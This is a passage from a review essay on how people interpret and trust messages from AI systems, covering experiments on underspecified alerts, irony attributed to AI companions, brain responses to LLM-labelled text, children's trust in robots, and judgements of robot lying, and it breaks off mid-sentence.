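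When the alert was underspecified, participants also made the correct click about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to click after the alert ended, apparently because they needed to work out what was missing, but this took less time than the assistant would have needed to say it.

The half-second advantage is less secure than the accuracy figures. A preregistered analysis of speed found no reliable difference between the two kinds of alert (p = .10). The planner also gave most of its full alerts about problems that were missing from the briefing, so participants may have responded faster to the short alerts partly because they were already expecting the problems in them. In support of this explanation, participants responded more slowly to the planner's full alerts than to the baseline's, but the difference disappeared once the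 analysis accounted for whether the briefing had covered the problem.

The 29.0% figure is also a low baseline, because it describes a listener who cannot see the screen. A participant who had forgotten the briefing could still hear "battery low", check four battery levels and click the one below the threshold.

However, participants used what they had learned in the briefing as well as what they could see. Before each scene, they marked whether they expected each reading to become critical, with "no", "maybe" or "yes". Among the readings that an alert could refer to, each step up this scale raised a reading's odds of being clicked first by 58%, even after Das and colleagues controlled for the number on the screen.

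Some underspecified alerts matched two critical readings at once, and participants caught both 70% of the time. Das and colleagues take this as further evidence that people used prior knowledge to interpret the alerts. But the task was to click every critical reading, so participants had a reason to keep looking however they understood the alert.

### Why people detected more problems with the planner

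Participants detected 85.8% of all critical problems with the planner and 78.5% with the baseline. Das and colleagues caution that this does not show that leaving words out caused the improvement, because the assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when. Another reason for doubt is the number of the planner's spoken alerts that were underspecified, which can be counted from the published alert schedules.

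| Scenes | Detected with planner | Detected with baseline | Difference | Underspecified alerts from planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing covered most problems | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 points (p = .17) | 15 of 26 |
| Briefing covered few problems | 86.0% | 74.5% | 11.5 points (p < .001) | 6 of 23 |
| All | 85.8% | 78.5% | 7.3 points (p = .003) | 21 of 49 |

The planner helped most in the scenes with a sparse briefing, where it left out the least. In seven of those ten scenes, all its spoken alerts were complete. The researchers had predicted that it would help well-informed listeners most, because they can best fill in missing words.

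A better explanation is that the planner chose more useful problems to mention. It gave alerts for 94.1% of the problems missing from the briefings, compared with 38.3% for the baseline. The gap was largest for problems that arose late in a scene, none of which the baseline had time to mention. The planner covered 83.2% of these. Its users caught 89.5% of the late problems, compared with 47.3% for baseline users.

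Some of this advantage came from information that a real assistant would not have. Das and colleagues say that the planner assumes perfect knowledge of the user's awareness and of future events. It could therefore reserve time for a late problem before it occurred, while the baseline reported only what had already happened.

A new experiment could measure the effect of wording alone by adding an assistant that chooses problems as the planner does but always names them in full. This assistant would sometimes run out of time. In the scene shown earlier, the planner's three alerts would have taken nine time steps in full, and only seven were available. Leaving words out probably helped in crowded scenes like this one, but we can't tell from the original experiment how much.

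Participants rated the planner helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the baseline in 83.8%, and they did not find the task more mentally demanding with the planner. These ratings may also reflect which problems the planner chose. Participants were divided about the missing words. One enjoyed supplying the answers, while another wrote, "I feel that only partly providing an answer slowed me down."

### Completing an alert without presuming cooperation

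The experiment cannot measure a machine discount, because no group believed that the speaker was human. People might have completed the same alerts more readily, or just as readily, for a human colleague.

Das and colleagues suggest that the setting made a difference, and do not claim to have overturned the ChatGPT result. In the cover story, "Mission Control" gave the participant and the assistant the same briefing, and the researchers told participants that the assistant would help them. This may have made the assistant seem like a partner instead of a tool, a difference that seemed to matter in Peña and colleagues' experiment. But Das and colleagues' experiment had no group without the shared briefing, so this remains a guess.

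Participants also may not have needed to think about the assistant's aims. Someone who hears a smoke alarm while making toast will check the toaster without attributing any intention to the alarm. Similarly, a participant who expected drone 1's battery to fail and then heard "battery low" could conclude that the alert was about drone 1 without asking why the assistant hadn't named the drone. The participant had to assume that the alert was true, but people also assume this about smoke alarms.

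In the reference game, a participant who had no reason to expect one object over another could favour the target only by considering what the speaker would have said. In the drone task, the briefing made one problem more likely from the start, so participants could have favoured that problem mostly because they already expected it.

Suppose a participant thinks a low battery is nine times as likely on drone 1 as on the other three drones combined. If the assistant leaves out drone numbers at random, there is a 90% chance that "battery low" refers to drone 1. If it instead always leaves out the number when the briefing has covered the problem, but only one time in ten otherwise, the probability rises to 99% (90/91). A participant who recognises that the assistant is adapting to the briefing can be more confident, but one who doesn't will still click drone 1, and can check the number on the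 screen first.

The planner's design does not require listeners to presume cooperation. It predicts how people will interpret an alert by using a model of a listener. Das and colleagues have this modelled listener treat the assistant as a naive interface that picks any true alert without considering what the listener knows. The planner does take the listener's knowledge into account, but the strategy can succeed without the listener realising this.

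Participants' ratings of competence and trust did not reliably differ between the planner and the baseline. The ratings were more closely related to participants' general views of AI tools than to which assistant they used. Das and colleagues conclude that people can fill in what an AI's messages leave out without thinking it unusually competent or trustworthy.

A more direct test would give everyone the same briefing and alerts but vary the explanation for the missing words. One group could be told that the assistant has read the briefing and shortens its alerts accordingly, and another that a bad connection cuts out words at random. Participants would have to answer before seeing the numbers, so that they could not look up the problem. If people take the assistant's cooperation into account, the first group should favour the problem from the briefing more strongly than the second. A third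 group, told that a human colleague was shortening the alerts, would show whether people interpret them differently when they think the source is human.

### Whether silence means that all is well

Filling in the missing part of an alert is different from drawing a conclusion about something the assistant never mentions. In the scene shown earlier, the planner gave no alert for drone 3's wind speed. A participant who thought "it would have told me" would have wrongly concluded that the wind speed was safe. People make the same inference when they conclude that a pharmacy is closed because a voice assistant did not list it.

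*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), defines *compliance* as acting on an alert and *reliance* as accepting the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. The results on underspecified alerts concern compliance.

A user should interpret the planner's silence differently depending on what the briefing covered. Across the 20 scenes, the briefings covered 36 problems, and the planner gave no alert for 16 of them, so its silence about a briefed problem was no sign of safety. Silence was much more informative about readings the briefing had not mentioned. Of those that also got no alert from the planner, only about 0.5% became critical (2 of 412), compared with about 5% for the baseline (21 of 431). An ideal listener would therefore infer that the planner would have mentioned a problem unless the briefing already had.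 This inference presumes a cooperative speaker, because it depends on the planner having left things out for the listener's benefit.

The data cannot show whether participants reasoned this way, or even whether they took silence to mean safety. After each scene, they again marked every reading "no", "maybe" or "yes", but "no" was the default. Participants could have left that answer unchanged because they had concluded that a reading was safe or because they had never thought about it. Das and colleagues also scored these answers only for readings that had become critical, so the published scores don't cover the safe ones.

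The clicks do not settle the question either. Baseline users missed more than half of the late problems, for which they received no specific alert. They may have relied on the assistant to name any problem, or they may have failed to notice one number among 24 in the time they had. A group with no assistant would have helped distinguish these explanations. Nearly all the problems that the planner omitted were in the briefing, so participants who clicked on them could have been following the briefing. Only two of the 70 problems came with neither a warning in the briefing nor an alert from the planner.

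People may even have learned from the planner's omissions not to rely on its silence. Drnec and colleagues report that users check a system more often after seeing it miss problems. A participant who found an expected problem on the screen but heard nothing about it might well have become more watchful.

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, made the kind of comparison that the drone experiment lacks. They showed 46 drivers short dashcam videos and asked whether a hazard was on the left or the right. One block had no warning sounds, while in the other, beeps accompanied 80% of the hazards. If drivers had relied on the beeps, they should have found the remaining 20% more slowly than hazards in the block without sounds, but there was no reliable difference. However, every video contained a hazard, so drivers had no reason to take silence as a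 sign of safety.

In a second experiment, with 48 other drivers, half of the videos were safe and some of the beeps were false alarms. Missing beeps again had no reliable effect on how drivers responded to hazards, and neither did beeps that correctly signalled a hazard. Drivers seem to have ignored the beeps and, if so, they had no reason to infer anything when one was missing.

People who have used a device for years may behave differently. Meng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?*, interviewed 37 people with diabetes over eight years as they moved from simple glucose meters to systems that predict problems and deliver insulin automatically. Many came to interpret their readings less and respond mainly to alarms, and some said they assumed their condition was normal if they heard no alert. This is direct evidence that they relied on the device, but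 not necessarily that they presumed it was cooperative. They may have learned from experience that the alarm usually sounds when something is wrong, as people do with a smoke alarm.

An explicit report of finding nothing can have a similar effect. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people used a tool that checked a chatbot's answers for possible risks and displayed "No issues detected" when it found none. Some users took this to mean that the answer was accurate or safe. The message means only that the tool detected no issues, so these users were also assuming that it would have detected any that existed.

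## Irony attributed to an AI

A user who hears no alert doesn't have to infer anything from the silence, but an ironic reply needs explaining. If a person says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You eat so healthily!", the reply is plainly false, and anyone reading it has to work out why the speaker said it. For Grice, irony flouts the maxim of Quality, and the listener usually takes the speaker to mean the opposite, but a speaker who had misunderstood could use the same words.

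To decide whether a false remark is ironic or mistaken, a listener needs beliefs about what the speaker thinks. Utsumi, Watanabe and Wakayama (2013), in *Do people understand irony from computers?*, give the example of a friend who has waited half an hour for you at a cinema and says, "You are always so punctual!" To hear this as irony, you must suppose that the friend knows you are late and expects you to see that the remark is false. Someone who thinks a machine has no such beliefs or expectations should take its false remarks as mistakes.

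### Fried chicken and an AI companion

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) tested this with native Mandarin speakers in *When AI companions become witty*, which they later revised as *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*. Of the 59 people in the final sample, 30 read short dialogues that they believed were between two people. The other 29 read the same dialogues but believed the second line came from the first person's AI companion. The researchers described this companion as a system built in their laboratory, so that participants would not bring in opinions about a particular product.

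The remark about healthy eating followed either the fried chicken, which made it ironic, or a day of eating salad, which made it literal. Each participant read 40 ironic dialogues, 40 literal ones and 80 neutral fillers. The irony was clear to other readers in a pretest, who rated the ironic versions 6.59 out of 7 for irony on average and the literal versions 1.59.

Afterwards, participants reviewed the dialogues and chose an explanation for each remark they judged not to match what the first person had said. The table shows their choices for the ironic dialogues, excluding "other" reasons.

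| Explanation | Remark from a person | Remark from an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (75%) | 634 (56%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (16%) | 455 (40%) |
| Politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (4%) |

The differences in irony (p = .005) and misunderstanding (p < .001) remain clear after accounting for each participant having made many choices. The difference in politeness is less certain (p = .058), but it fits the same pattern, since a polite untruth is also deliberate. Counting irony and politeness together, participants treated 84% of the person's mismatched remarks as deliberate, compared with 60% of the AI's.

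Rao and colleagues call this a partial *intentional stance*, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims. Participants took this stance less often towards the AI, which counts against the idea that they carried over their habits unchanged. Yet irony was still their most common explanation for the AI's remarks. When they heard irony, the source they had in mind made little difference to whether they called it sarcastic or humorous.

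### Doubting its aims or its understanding

Wu and Cai's objection, that a low opinion of the AI's knowledge would produce the same result, is easy to put into numbers. The odds of irony against misunderstanding were 4.8 to 1 for the person (842/177) and 1.4 to 1 for the AI (634/455). For a reader following Bayes' rule, these odds depend on two estimates of how the speaker would respond to news of the fried chicken:

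odds of irony = P(ironic praise) / P(mistaken praise)

Suppose a reader expects a person to respond with ironic praise 24% of the time and with mistaken praise 5% of the time. The odds that the person's praise is ironic are then 4.8 to 1. For an AI, the odds fall to 1.4 to 1 if the reader expects it to be ironic just as often but to misunderstand 17% of the time. They fall by the same amount if the reader expects the AI to misunderstand as often as a person but to be ironic only 7% of the time. The counts fit both sets of beliefs. Even a reader who expects less irony from the AI needn't doubt that it has intentions, because the reader might think that its developers trained it to be earnest.

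Listeners sometimes discount irony from people too, though nobody doubts that people have intentions. Caffarra, Michell and Martin (2018), in *The impact of foreign accent on irony interpretation*, played 41 Spanish listeners stories told in Spanish by native speakers and by British speakers with a clear accent. Some stories contained ironic praise, such as saying that a man cooks very badly after he has made a delicious dinner. Listeners rated this praise as slightly less ironic, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, when the speaker had a British accent. They may have doubted that foreigners could manage such an unusual kind of irony. They also believed that people in English-speaking countries use irony less than Spaniards do.

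The accent made no detectable difference to ironic criticism, the more common kind of irony, in which the speaker uses words of praise to find fault. The remark about fried chicken is an example. Participants therefore seem to have doubted the AI more than the Spanish listeners doubted the British speakers, or to have doubted something else about it. The comparison is rough because the Spanish listeners rated how ironic each story was and could not choose "misunderstanding" as an explanation.

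A small change to the dialogues would help separate the two kinds of doubt. If the companion replied, "Fried chicken all day? You eat so healthily!", readers would know it had at least registered what the person ate. If they still chose irony less often for the AI, misunderstanding would be a less plausible explanation. It would also help to ask participants how intelligent they thought the AI was, which the researchers acknowledge they did not do.

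### What the brain recordings add

Participants wore electrodes on their scalps while they read the dialogues. Averaging the electrical signals that follow a particular word over many trials gives an *event-related potential*, the brain's typical response to that word. Researchers name parts of this response by their direction and rough timing. The *P200* is a positive shift about 200 milliseconds after the word appears, and the *P600* is a later positive shift that begins at around 500 milliseconds in irony experiments.

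The P200 and P600 were both larger when the word "healthily" followed fried chicken than when it followed salad. In the revised analysis, the difference in the P200 was 0.50 microvolts when the remark came from a person and 0.21 when it came from the AI. For the P600, the figures were 0.62 and 0.35. Rao and colleagues associate the P200 with noticing that something does not fit, and the P600 with the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out what the speaker intended. They conclude that participants put less effort into recovering an intention from the AI's words.

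Part of the difference in the P600 may arise because participants read fewer of the AI's remarks as ironic, which their choices had already shown. The averages include remarks that participants later attributed to misunderstanding, and the AI group had more of these. If the P600 grew only when someone read a remark as ironic, the lower share of ironic readings would reduce 0.62 to about 0.46 (0.62 × 56/75). That would account for more than half of the drop, even if both groups put the same effort into the remarks they read as ironic.

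The P200 is even harder to interpret. *A strong wink between verbal and emoji-based irony* reports a P200 to ironic emojis in 25 people who had taken the messages literally, so a P200 does not show that a reader has understood the irony. The response also depends on what readers expect of a human speaker. *The communicative style of a speaker can affect language comprehension?* (2010) compared responses to speakers who differed in how often they used irony, and found a larger P200 when a remark suited the speaker's usual style. Caffarra, Motamed Haeri and colleagues, in *When is irony influenced by communicative constraints?*, found that a speaker's accent affected the response to irony from as early as 150 milliseconds. A smaller P200 for the AI might therefore mean only that participants did not expect it to be ironic.

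The statistical analyses also overstate the certainty of the brain results. The P200 and P600 analyses used more than 260,000 readings from 62 electrodes, many of which pick up nearly the same signal. These analyses did not let the effect of irony vary between participants or between dialogues. An analysis of the period between the P200 and P600, which let the effect of the label vary between dialogues, had a standard error of 0.53 microvolts, compared with 0.06 for the P200 and 0.09 for the P600. With a standard error that large, neither reported difference would be distinguishable from chance.

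The two versions of the article also report opposite results for participants who considered AI sincere. In the 2025 abstract by Rao and colleagues, these people showed *larger* P200 and P600 effects for the AI's irony, which the researchers took as a sign that they were more willing to credit the AI with intentions. In the revised version the effects are *smaller*, and the researchers suggest that people who see AI as sincere find its irony easier to understand. They therefore interpret a small P600 effect in two ways in the same article, as a sign that participants looked less hard for an intention behind an AI's irony than a person's, and as a sign that those who consider AI sincere found one more easily. The finding about sincerity can't support either interpretation until someone repeats the experiment.

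### Puns are just as funny from an AI

The same team's study of humour shows that brain responses can differ even when people's judgements do not. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *A funny companion*, analysed data from 57 Mandarin speakers who received puns from a partner they believed was either an AI companion or another person. The partner sent a set-up, and participants had up to ten seconds to guess the four-character punchline. One set-up described a turtle's heart shaped like an arrow. The punchline was a well-known idiom for longing to go home, whose first character, "return", sounds the same as "turtle".

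On a five-point scale, participants rated the puns 1.94 points funnier than ordinary uses of the idioms when they came from the AI, and 1.63 points funnier when they came from a person. The difference between the two sources was not statistically significant (p = .088). Participants found the AI's puns as easy to understand as the person's.

Their brain responses to the AI and the person nevertheless differed. Puns usually increase the N400, a negative shift about 400 milliseconds after a word that is hard to fit into its context. The increase was 0.26 microvolts for the AI and 1.31 for the person. A later positive shift was larger for jokes that participants found funnier. It increased by 2.68 microvolts for the AI and 0.27 for the person. Rao and colleagues suggest that participants expected little of an AI's jokes, put less effort into them at first, and then responded strongly when the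 jokes succeeded.

This explanation concerns the AI's competence, but the researchers also suggest that participants may have been less motivated to work out what an AI meant. The label affected how participants interpreted ironic remarks but not how much they enjoyed puns. This may be because the experimenters had told them to expect jokes when reading the puns, so they didn't need to decide whether each pun was deliberate. Readers of the remark about fried chicken weren't told to expect a joke, so they had to decide whether the AI was making one.

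### Undeserved praise after a maths test

Utsumi and colleagues had earlier found no such reluctance to hear irony from a computer. They gave 53 students ten multiplications, such as 768 × 59, with 30 seconds for each. Every student then saw the same on-screen comment praising their "perfect calculation performance" and excellent speed. Some believed the comment came from an AI that had analysed their results and watched them through webcams. Others believed it came from a simple automatic system or a human judge. The researchers excluded eight students who had earned the praise, leaving 15 in each group.

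The groups did not reliably differ in how ironic they found the comment once the analysis controlled for the number of wrong answers (p = .22), but students who thought it came from the AI found it more sarcastic than the other two groups did. Students also rated how intentional the comment was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were 4.00 for the AI, 3.93 for the automatic system and 3.40 for the human judge. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony* describes the earlier ratings of intentionality as high, but none of these averages is above 4, the middle of the scale.

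The ratings of irony and intentionality were also almost unrelated within each group (correlations of .11, −.05 and .08). Utsumi and colleagues conclude that people often hear irony egocentrically, noticing that a remark clashes with what they themselves know without considering what the speaker believes. If so, irony is a less demanding test than it seems, because people can hear a machine's remark as ironic without attributing any intention to the machine.

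However, the evidence is weak because each group had only 15 students. The correlation of .11 in the AI group is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.43 to .59. The question may also have been ambiguous. A student could find it ironic that a computer had congratulated them on a poor result, just as it is ironic when a fire station burns down, without thinking that the computer meant the remark ironically.

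Rao and colleagues suggest that simple programs used to trigger automatic social habits, whereas modern AI is humanlike enough to make people consider whether it has intentions. Comparing the two experiments cannot test this, because they differ in much more than how sophisticated the machine was. The later experiment offered misunderstanding as an alternative, whereas Utsumi and colleagues asked students to rate irony, so a student who thought the program was faulty could still have rated its comment as fairly ironic.

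Participants in the later experiment were also overhearers, reading scripted exchanges between strangers, whereas the students who took the maths test were judging a comment about themselves. A student who has just got two answers wrong may well feel mocked by the word "perfect" before considering what the computer could have meant. The overhearers knew nothing about how the companion usually talked, while someone who uses an AI companion every day might know that it often teases. Rao and colleagues add that some of the dialogues may have seemed unnatural, and that participants may have been willing to blame an AI for this but reluctant to accuse a person of misunderstanding.

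## Expectations of truth from AI and robot speakers

Readers could hear irony in the AI companion's praise for a day of fried chicken only because they expect speakers to say what is true. Without that expectation, a plainly false remark would need no explanation. The expectation can be of *reliability*, meaning that what a speaker says usually turns out to be true, or of *truthfulness*, meaning that the speaker is trying to say what is true. An honest witness with poor eyesight is truthful but unreliable. A thermometer is reliable, though it isn't trying to do anything. Grice's maxim of Quality is that speakers should *try* to say what is true, so it concerns truthfulness.

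### Which expectation an implicature needs

When the technician says that "some" of the files were backed up, the owner's inference that others weren't depends first on the technician being truthful. The maxim of Quantity gives the technician a reason to say "all", and only the maxim of Quality rules it out. A technician who didn't care about the truth could have said "all" whatever had happened to the files, so the choice of "some" would reveal nothing about what the technician believes. Reliability matters next, when the owner decides whether to share the technician's belief that some files weren't backed up.

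People may judge a machine only by how often its statements are true, without having any opinion about what it is trying to do. A record of true statements is not enough to support an implicature. Suppose a program makes 1,000 backups, 900 complete and 100 partial, and prints "some of the files were backed up" every time. Its statements are always true, but an owner who infers that not all the files were backed up will be wrong 900 times.

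Suppose a second program is designed to print "all" for complete backups and "some" for partial ones, but prints the wrong word 5% of the time. It prints "some" for 45 complete backups and 95 partial ones, so an owner who infers "not all" will be right 68% of the time (95/140). Its statements are still slightly less reliable than the first program's, because it also prints "all" for five partial backups. The owner can draw the inference without assuming the second program has any aims, but needs to know that its developers designed it to choose between the two words, which a record of true statements doesn't show.

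In practice, people may not separate the two expectations. *Study shows intentions of information source can affect what Americans think* (2023) reports that people's judgements of a claim's truth were related to whether they thought its source intended to mislead.

### Nonsense and bad grammar from a language model

The team that ran the irony experiment also tested what people expect from the text of a large language model (LLM). *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies from an LLM versus human interlocutor* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2024) presented the first results at a conference, and *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM* is the full article. The team measured the N400, the brain response measured in the study of puns, which is larger when a word is unexpected or hard to fit into its context. The N400 *effect* is the difference between the responses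 to an odd word and an ordinary one in the same position.

In the first experiment, some sentences contained a word that made no sense, such as "Xiaoling set the moon and went to bed" instead of "set the clock". The analysis included 58 native Mandarin speakers. Half believed that an LLM had produced the sentences, and to make this convincing, this group first chatted with GPT-4 for about three minutes. The other half believed that earlier participants had produced them. Everyone read 40 nonsensical and 40 ordinary test sentences, mixed with 80 others, and judged whether each one made sense.

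The second experiment tested grammar with 56 other people. Its faulty sentences combined "tomorrow" with a particle that marks a past event, roughly as in "Tomorrow, Xiaoming ate a hamburger". The researchers looked at the P600, the later positive shift they had also measured in the irony experiment. The table shows, in microvolts, how much larger each response was to a faulty sentence than to an ordinary one.

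| Fault in the sentence | Response | Human label | LLM label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical word | N400 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Nonsensical word | P600 | 0.94 | 1.75 |
| Grammatical error | P600 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

When text was labelled as an LLM's, nonsense produced a smaller N400 effect and grammatical errors produced a larger P600 effect. Rao and colleagues conclude that people expect LLMs to write fluently but to be unreliable about facts. Wu and Cai assume the same in their illustration of the partner model, where they give an AI a high value for wording and a low one for knowledge. Among people who read the supposed LLM text, those who thought LLMs have more humanlike knowledge showed a larger N400 effect. This belief made no clear difference to how they responded to grammatical errors, which suggests that people judge an LLM's knowledge and its grammar separately.

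The evidence about grammar is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between the two labels was only marginally significant and, more surprisingly, participants showed almost no P600 to the errors when they thought a person had written the sentences, even though earlier studies had found one for the same kind of error. Rao and colleagues suggest that telling participants about a human author led them to expect mistakes.

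The results for nonsense have the same statistical problem as the brain results for irony. The analysis did not allow the effect of a nonsensical word to vary between participants, and its standard errors were about 0.04 microvolts. The grammar analysis did, and its standard errors were 0.4 to 0.5. If the uncertainty in the first experiment was really that large, the difference between 1.13 and 0.57 could easily be due to chance.

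Even a reliable N400 difference would not show that people disbelieve LLMs. *Validating the truth of propositions* describes a 1983 experiment in which the false sentence "A robin is a truck" and the true sentence "A robin is not a truck" produced equally large N400s, because "truck" is unexpected after "robin" in both. Farshchi (2026), in *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, argues that the N400 can reflect falsehood when the context makes a negated sentence predictable. But readers' expectations still affect the N400 in those contexts, and a reader may find a word less surprising without believing the sentence any less. "Set the moon" also differs from the plausible but false statements LLMs are known for. The full article acknowledges this and attributes the smaller N400 to a broader expectation that an LLM's output may be unpredictable.

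The P600 results also seem to conflict with the team's work on irony. In the irony study, the P600 effect was smaller under the AI label, and the researchers inferred that participants put less effort into finding an intention behind the AI's words. Here it was larger for both kinds of fault, and they suggest that people work harder to make sense of a faulty sentence from an LLM. Both explanations could be true if repairing a sentence differs from working out why someone said it, but neither study tested this.

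### Two conference studies from 2026

Two posters presented on the same day in September 2026 have different N400 results. Both are preliminary, with small samples and only brief published summaries.

Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story?*, found further support for the earlier result. Thirty-eight Czech speakers read two stories resembling fairy tales, one labelled as written by an AI and the other as written by a human, though people had written both. A quarter of the 130 sentences ended in a word that did not fit. These words produced a smaller N400 effect towards the back of the head when the story carried the AI label. The researchers conclude that people predict upcoming words less strongly when they think an AI wrote the text. They don't report the reduction in microvolts, so it is hard to compare with the one in the Mandarin study.

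Filimonova, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the brain similarly process information from an AI vs. a human*, tested factual statements instead. Twenty-nine people read Spanish sentences, each preceded by an icon showing whether it came from a human or an AI. Some statements were true (a dog's tongue is pink), some were false (a dog's tongue is black), and some were about things most people don't know (a giraffe's tongue is black). The source did not affect participants' ratings of how true the statements were. False and unknown statements produced larger N400s than true ones, and again the source made no detectable difference.

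The unknown statements are the best test of whether readers consider AI reliable. People can judge the colour of a dog's tongue for themselves, but for a giraffe's they must rely largely on the source. Readers who considered AI unreliable should have rated such statements as less likely to be true when they came from the AI. However, a sample of 29 could have missed a small difference.

The label did affect brain responses at the start of the sentence. In the block about facts, the N400 was larger for the AI, while the earlier P200 was larger for human sources, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = .054). Filimonova and colleagues suggest that an AI source makes the beginning of a sentence harder to process. But participants had just seen the icon and read almost nothing, so these responses can't reflect a judgement about whether the statement was true.

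In another block, participants read moral and immoral statements, such as "Cheating when playing is dishonest". Their agreement with the statements did not depend on the source either. Moral statements produced a larger P200 than immoral ones, and at the back of the head this difference was significant for human sources but not for the AI. That isn't enough to show that the effect differed between the two sources.

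The two posters' results may differ because the experiments tested different expectations. A fairy tale isn't supposed to be true, so a smaller N400 to a word that doesn't fit suggests that readers expected the AI's story to be less coherent. People could expect an AI to tell an incoherent story and still believe what it says about giraffes. The designs also differed in how often the source changed. Czech readers had a whole story to form an impression of the author, while Spanish readers saw a new icon before every sentence and may have stopped paying attention to the icons.

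### How children respond to a machine's mistakes

Experiments with children show more clearly how people respond to a machine's past accuracy. In a *selective trust* task, an informant first names familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, and then gives an unfamiliar object a new name. The experimenters test whether the child accepts the new name.

Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, gave 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, a voice assistant, a robot or a person as their informant. The children trusted accurate voice assistants and robots and distrusted inaccurate ones, but they tended to trust people even after hearing them make mistakes. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore and found a similar pattern among the younger ones.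 The older children distrusted inaccurate robots and people about equally. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person.

One possible explanation is that young children presume truthfulness in people but not in machines. A child who hears an adult call a ball a book may think the adult is joking or made a mistake, and still expect help with the next word. The same child may judge a robot only by its record. Another possible explanation is that children accept an adult's word because they are used to doing what adults tell them. Geng and colleagues found that children's beliefs about an informant's agency explained some of the variation in their trust of voice assistants and people. This fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

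Children often choose a robot over a human as a source of information. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports an online experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer with 111 children aged three to six. The children preferred whichever informant had been accurate, and they preferred the robot when both had been. Older children favoured the human more than younger children did. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, five-year-olds preferred to learn words from a robot, although they knew it had mechanical insides, while three-year-olds trusted the robot and the human equally. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports a similar change with age when the informants used gestures instead of words.

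Children also take the topic into account. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared children aged four to five with those aged seven to eight. The older children trusted a voice assistant more for facts and a human more for personal information about the experimenter, who was the human's friend. The partner model predicts this, since a listener who tracks what each partner knows shouldn't trust either about everything.

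By about five, then, children can rely on a machine without thinking that it is alive. But accepting a new word requires less than drawing an implicature, because the child doesn't have to consider what else the machine could have said.

### Whether a robot can lie

Judgements about lying are a better test of truthfulness, because an honest mistake is not a lie. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) analysed answers from 333 Americans who read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but tells the guest that the manager is not in the hotel. In one version the manager is in her office, and in the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so Ken's statement is accidentally true.

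The table shows how many people said that Ken had lied and how many said that Ken had intended to deceive the guest. The figures for intention come from Kneer's statistical model.

| Ken's statement | Receptionist | Ken lied | Ken intended to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Human | 92% | 83% |
| False | Robot | 92% | 85% |
| Accidentally true | Human | 75% | 97% |
| Accidentally true | Robot | 64% | 78% |

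Most people said that the robot had lied even when its statement was accidentally true and gave the guest correct information. They must therefore have been judging its truthfulness by what it was trying to do, not by whether its information was reliable. They were less willing to say that the robot intended to deceive than that the human did (p < .001), but the difference in judgements of lying was not statistically significant (p = .125). They blamed the robot and the human about equally.

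These results show that people can hold a machine to a standard of truthfulness, but not that they usually do. The story said what Ken thought and described the robot as able to make its own decisions, whereas someone talking to a chatbot has to decide whether it thinks anything. Participants might also have applied the word "lie" to a fictional robot as they would to a character in a film, without believing that real robots have intentions. Kneer recommends testing other stories and having people meet deceptive robots in person.

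Some theorists deny that present chatbots can lie. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) argues that ChatGPT can mislead people but can't intend to, because it has no concept of truth beyond what commonly occurs in its data. Kneer would reply that ordinary people's views matter more for how they treat robots, even if those views are mistaken under a demanding philosophical theory.

People also recognise that a machine can deceive without saying anything false. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people read about a robot that lied, one that concealed an ability, or one that appeared to have an ability it lacked. They considered concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least.

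### General distrust and belief in a single statement

When asked, people often say they trust AI less than they trust humans. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), average trust in an online commenter was 3.69 when the commenter was labeled "human" and 2.93 when labeled "AI". In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people rated their trust in health information at 4.04 out of 5 when it was labeled as coming from a human professional and 3.82 when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

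These differences may arise because naming a person as the source, especially a professional, raises trust, rather than because the AI label lowers it. In *Label Over Logic?*, trust was 2.83 when there was no label, slightly below the figure for AI. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 people who read texts marked as AI-produced with 391 who saw no source. It found no significant difference in how trustworthy they considered the texts or whether they intended to act on them.

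The gap can also disappear when people have to decide what to do with a particular statement. Buchanan and Hickman (2024), in *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, had participants choose whether to trust a statement, reject it or pay to have it checked. Those who knew whether ChatGPT or a human had written it were equally sceptical of both. Those who didn't know trusted statements more when they believed a human had written them, but they may have guessed "ChatGPT" because a statement looked wrong.

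Longer messages give a similar result. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but participants saw either a label attributing the message to an expert AI, a label attributing it to a human policy expert, or no label. About nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the labels did not significantly affect support or how accurate people thought the message was. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The results are therefore consistent with people modestly discounting messages from AI, but not with anything close to a refusal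 to believe them.

People can consistently distrust AI in general and still believe most of what it says, because a statement's own plausibility also counts. By Bayes' rule:

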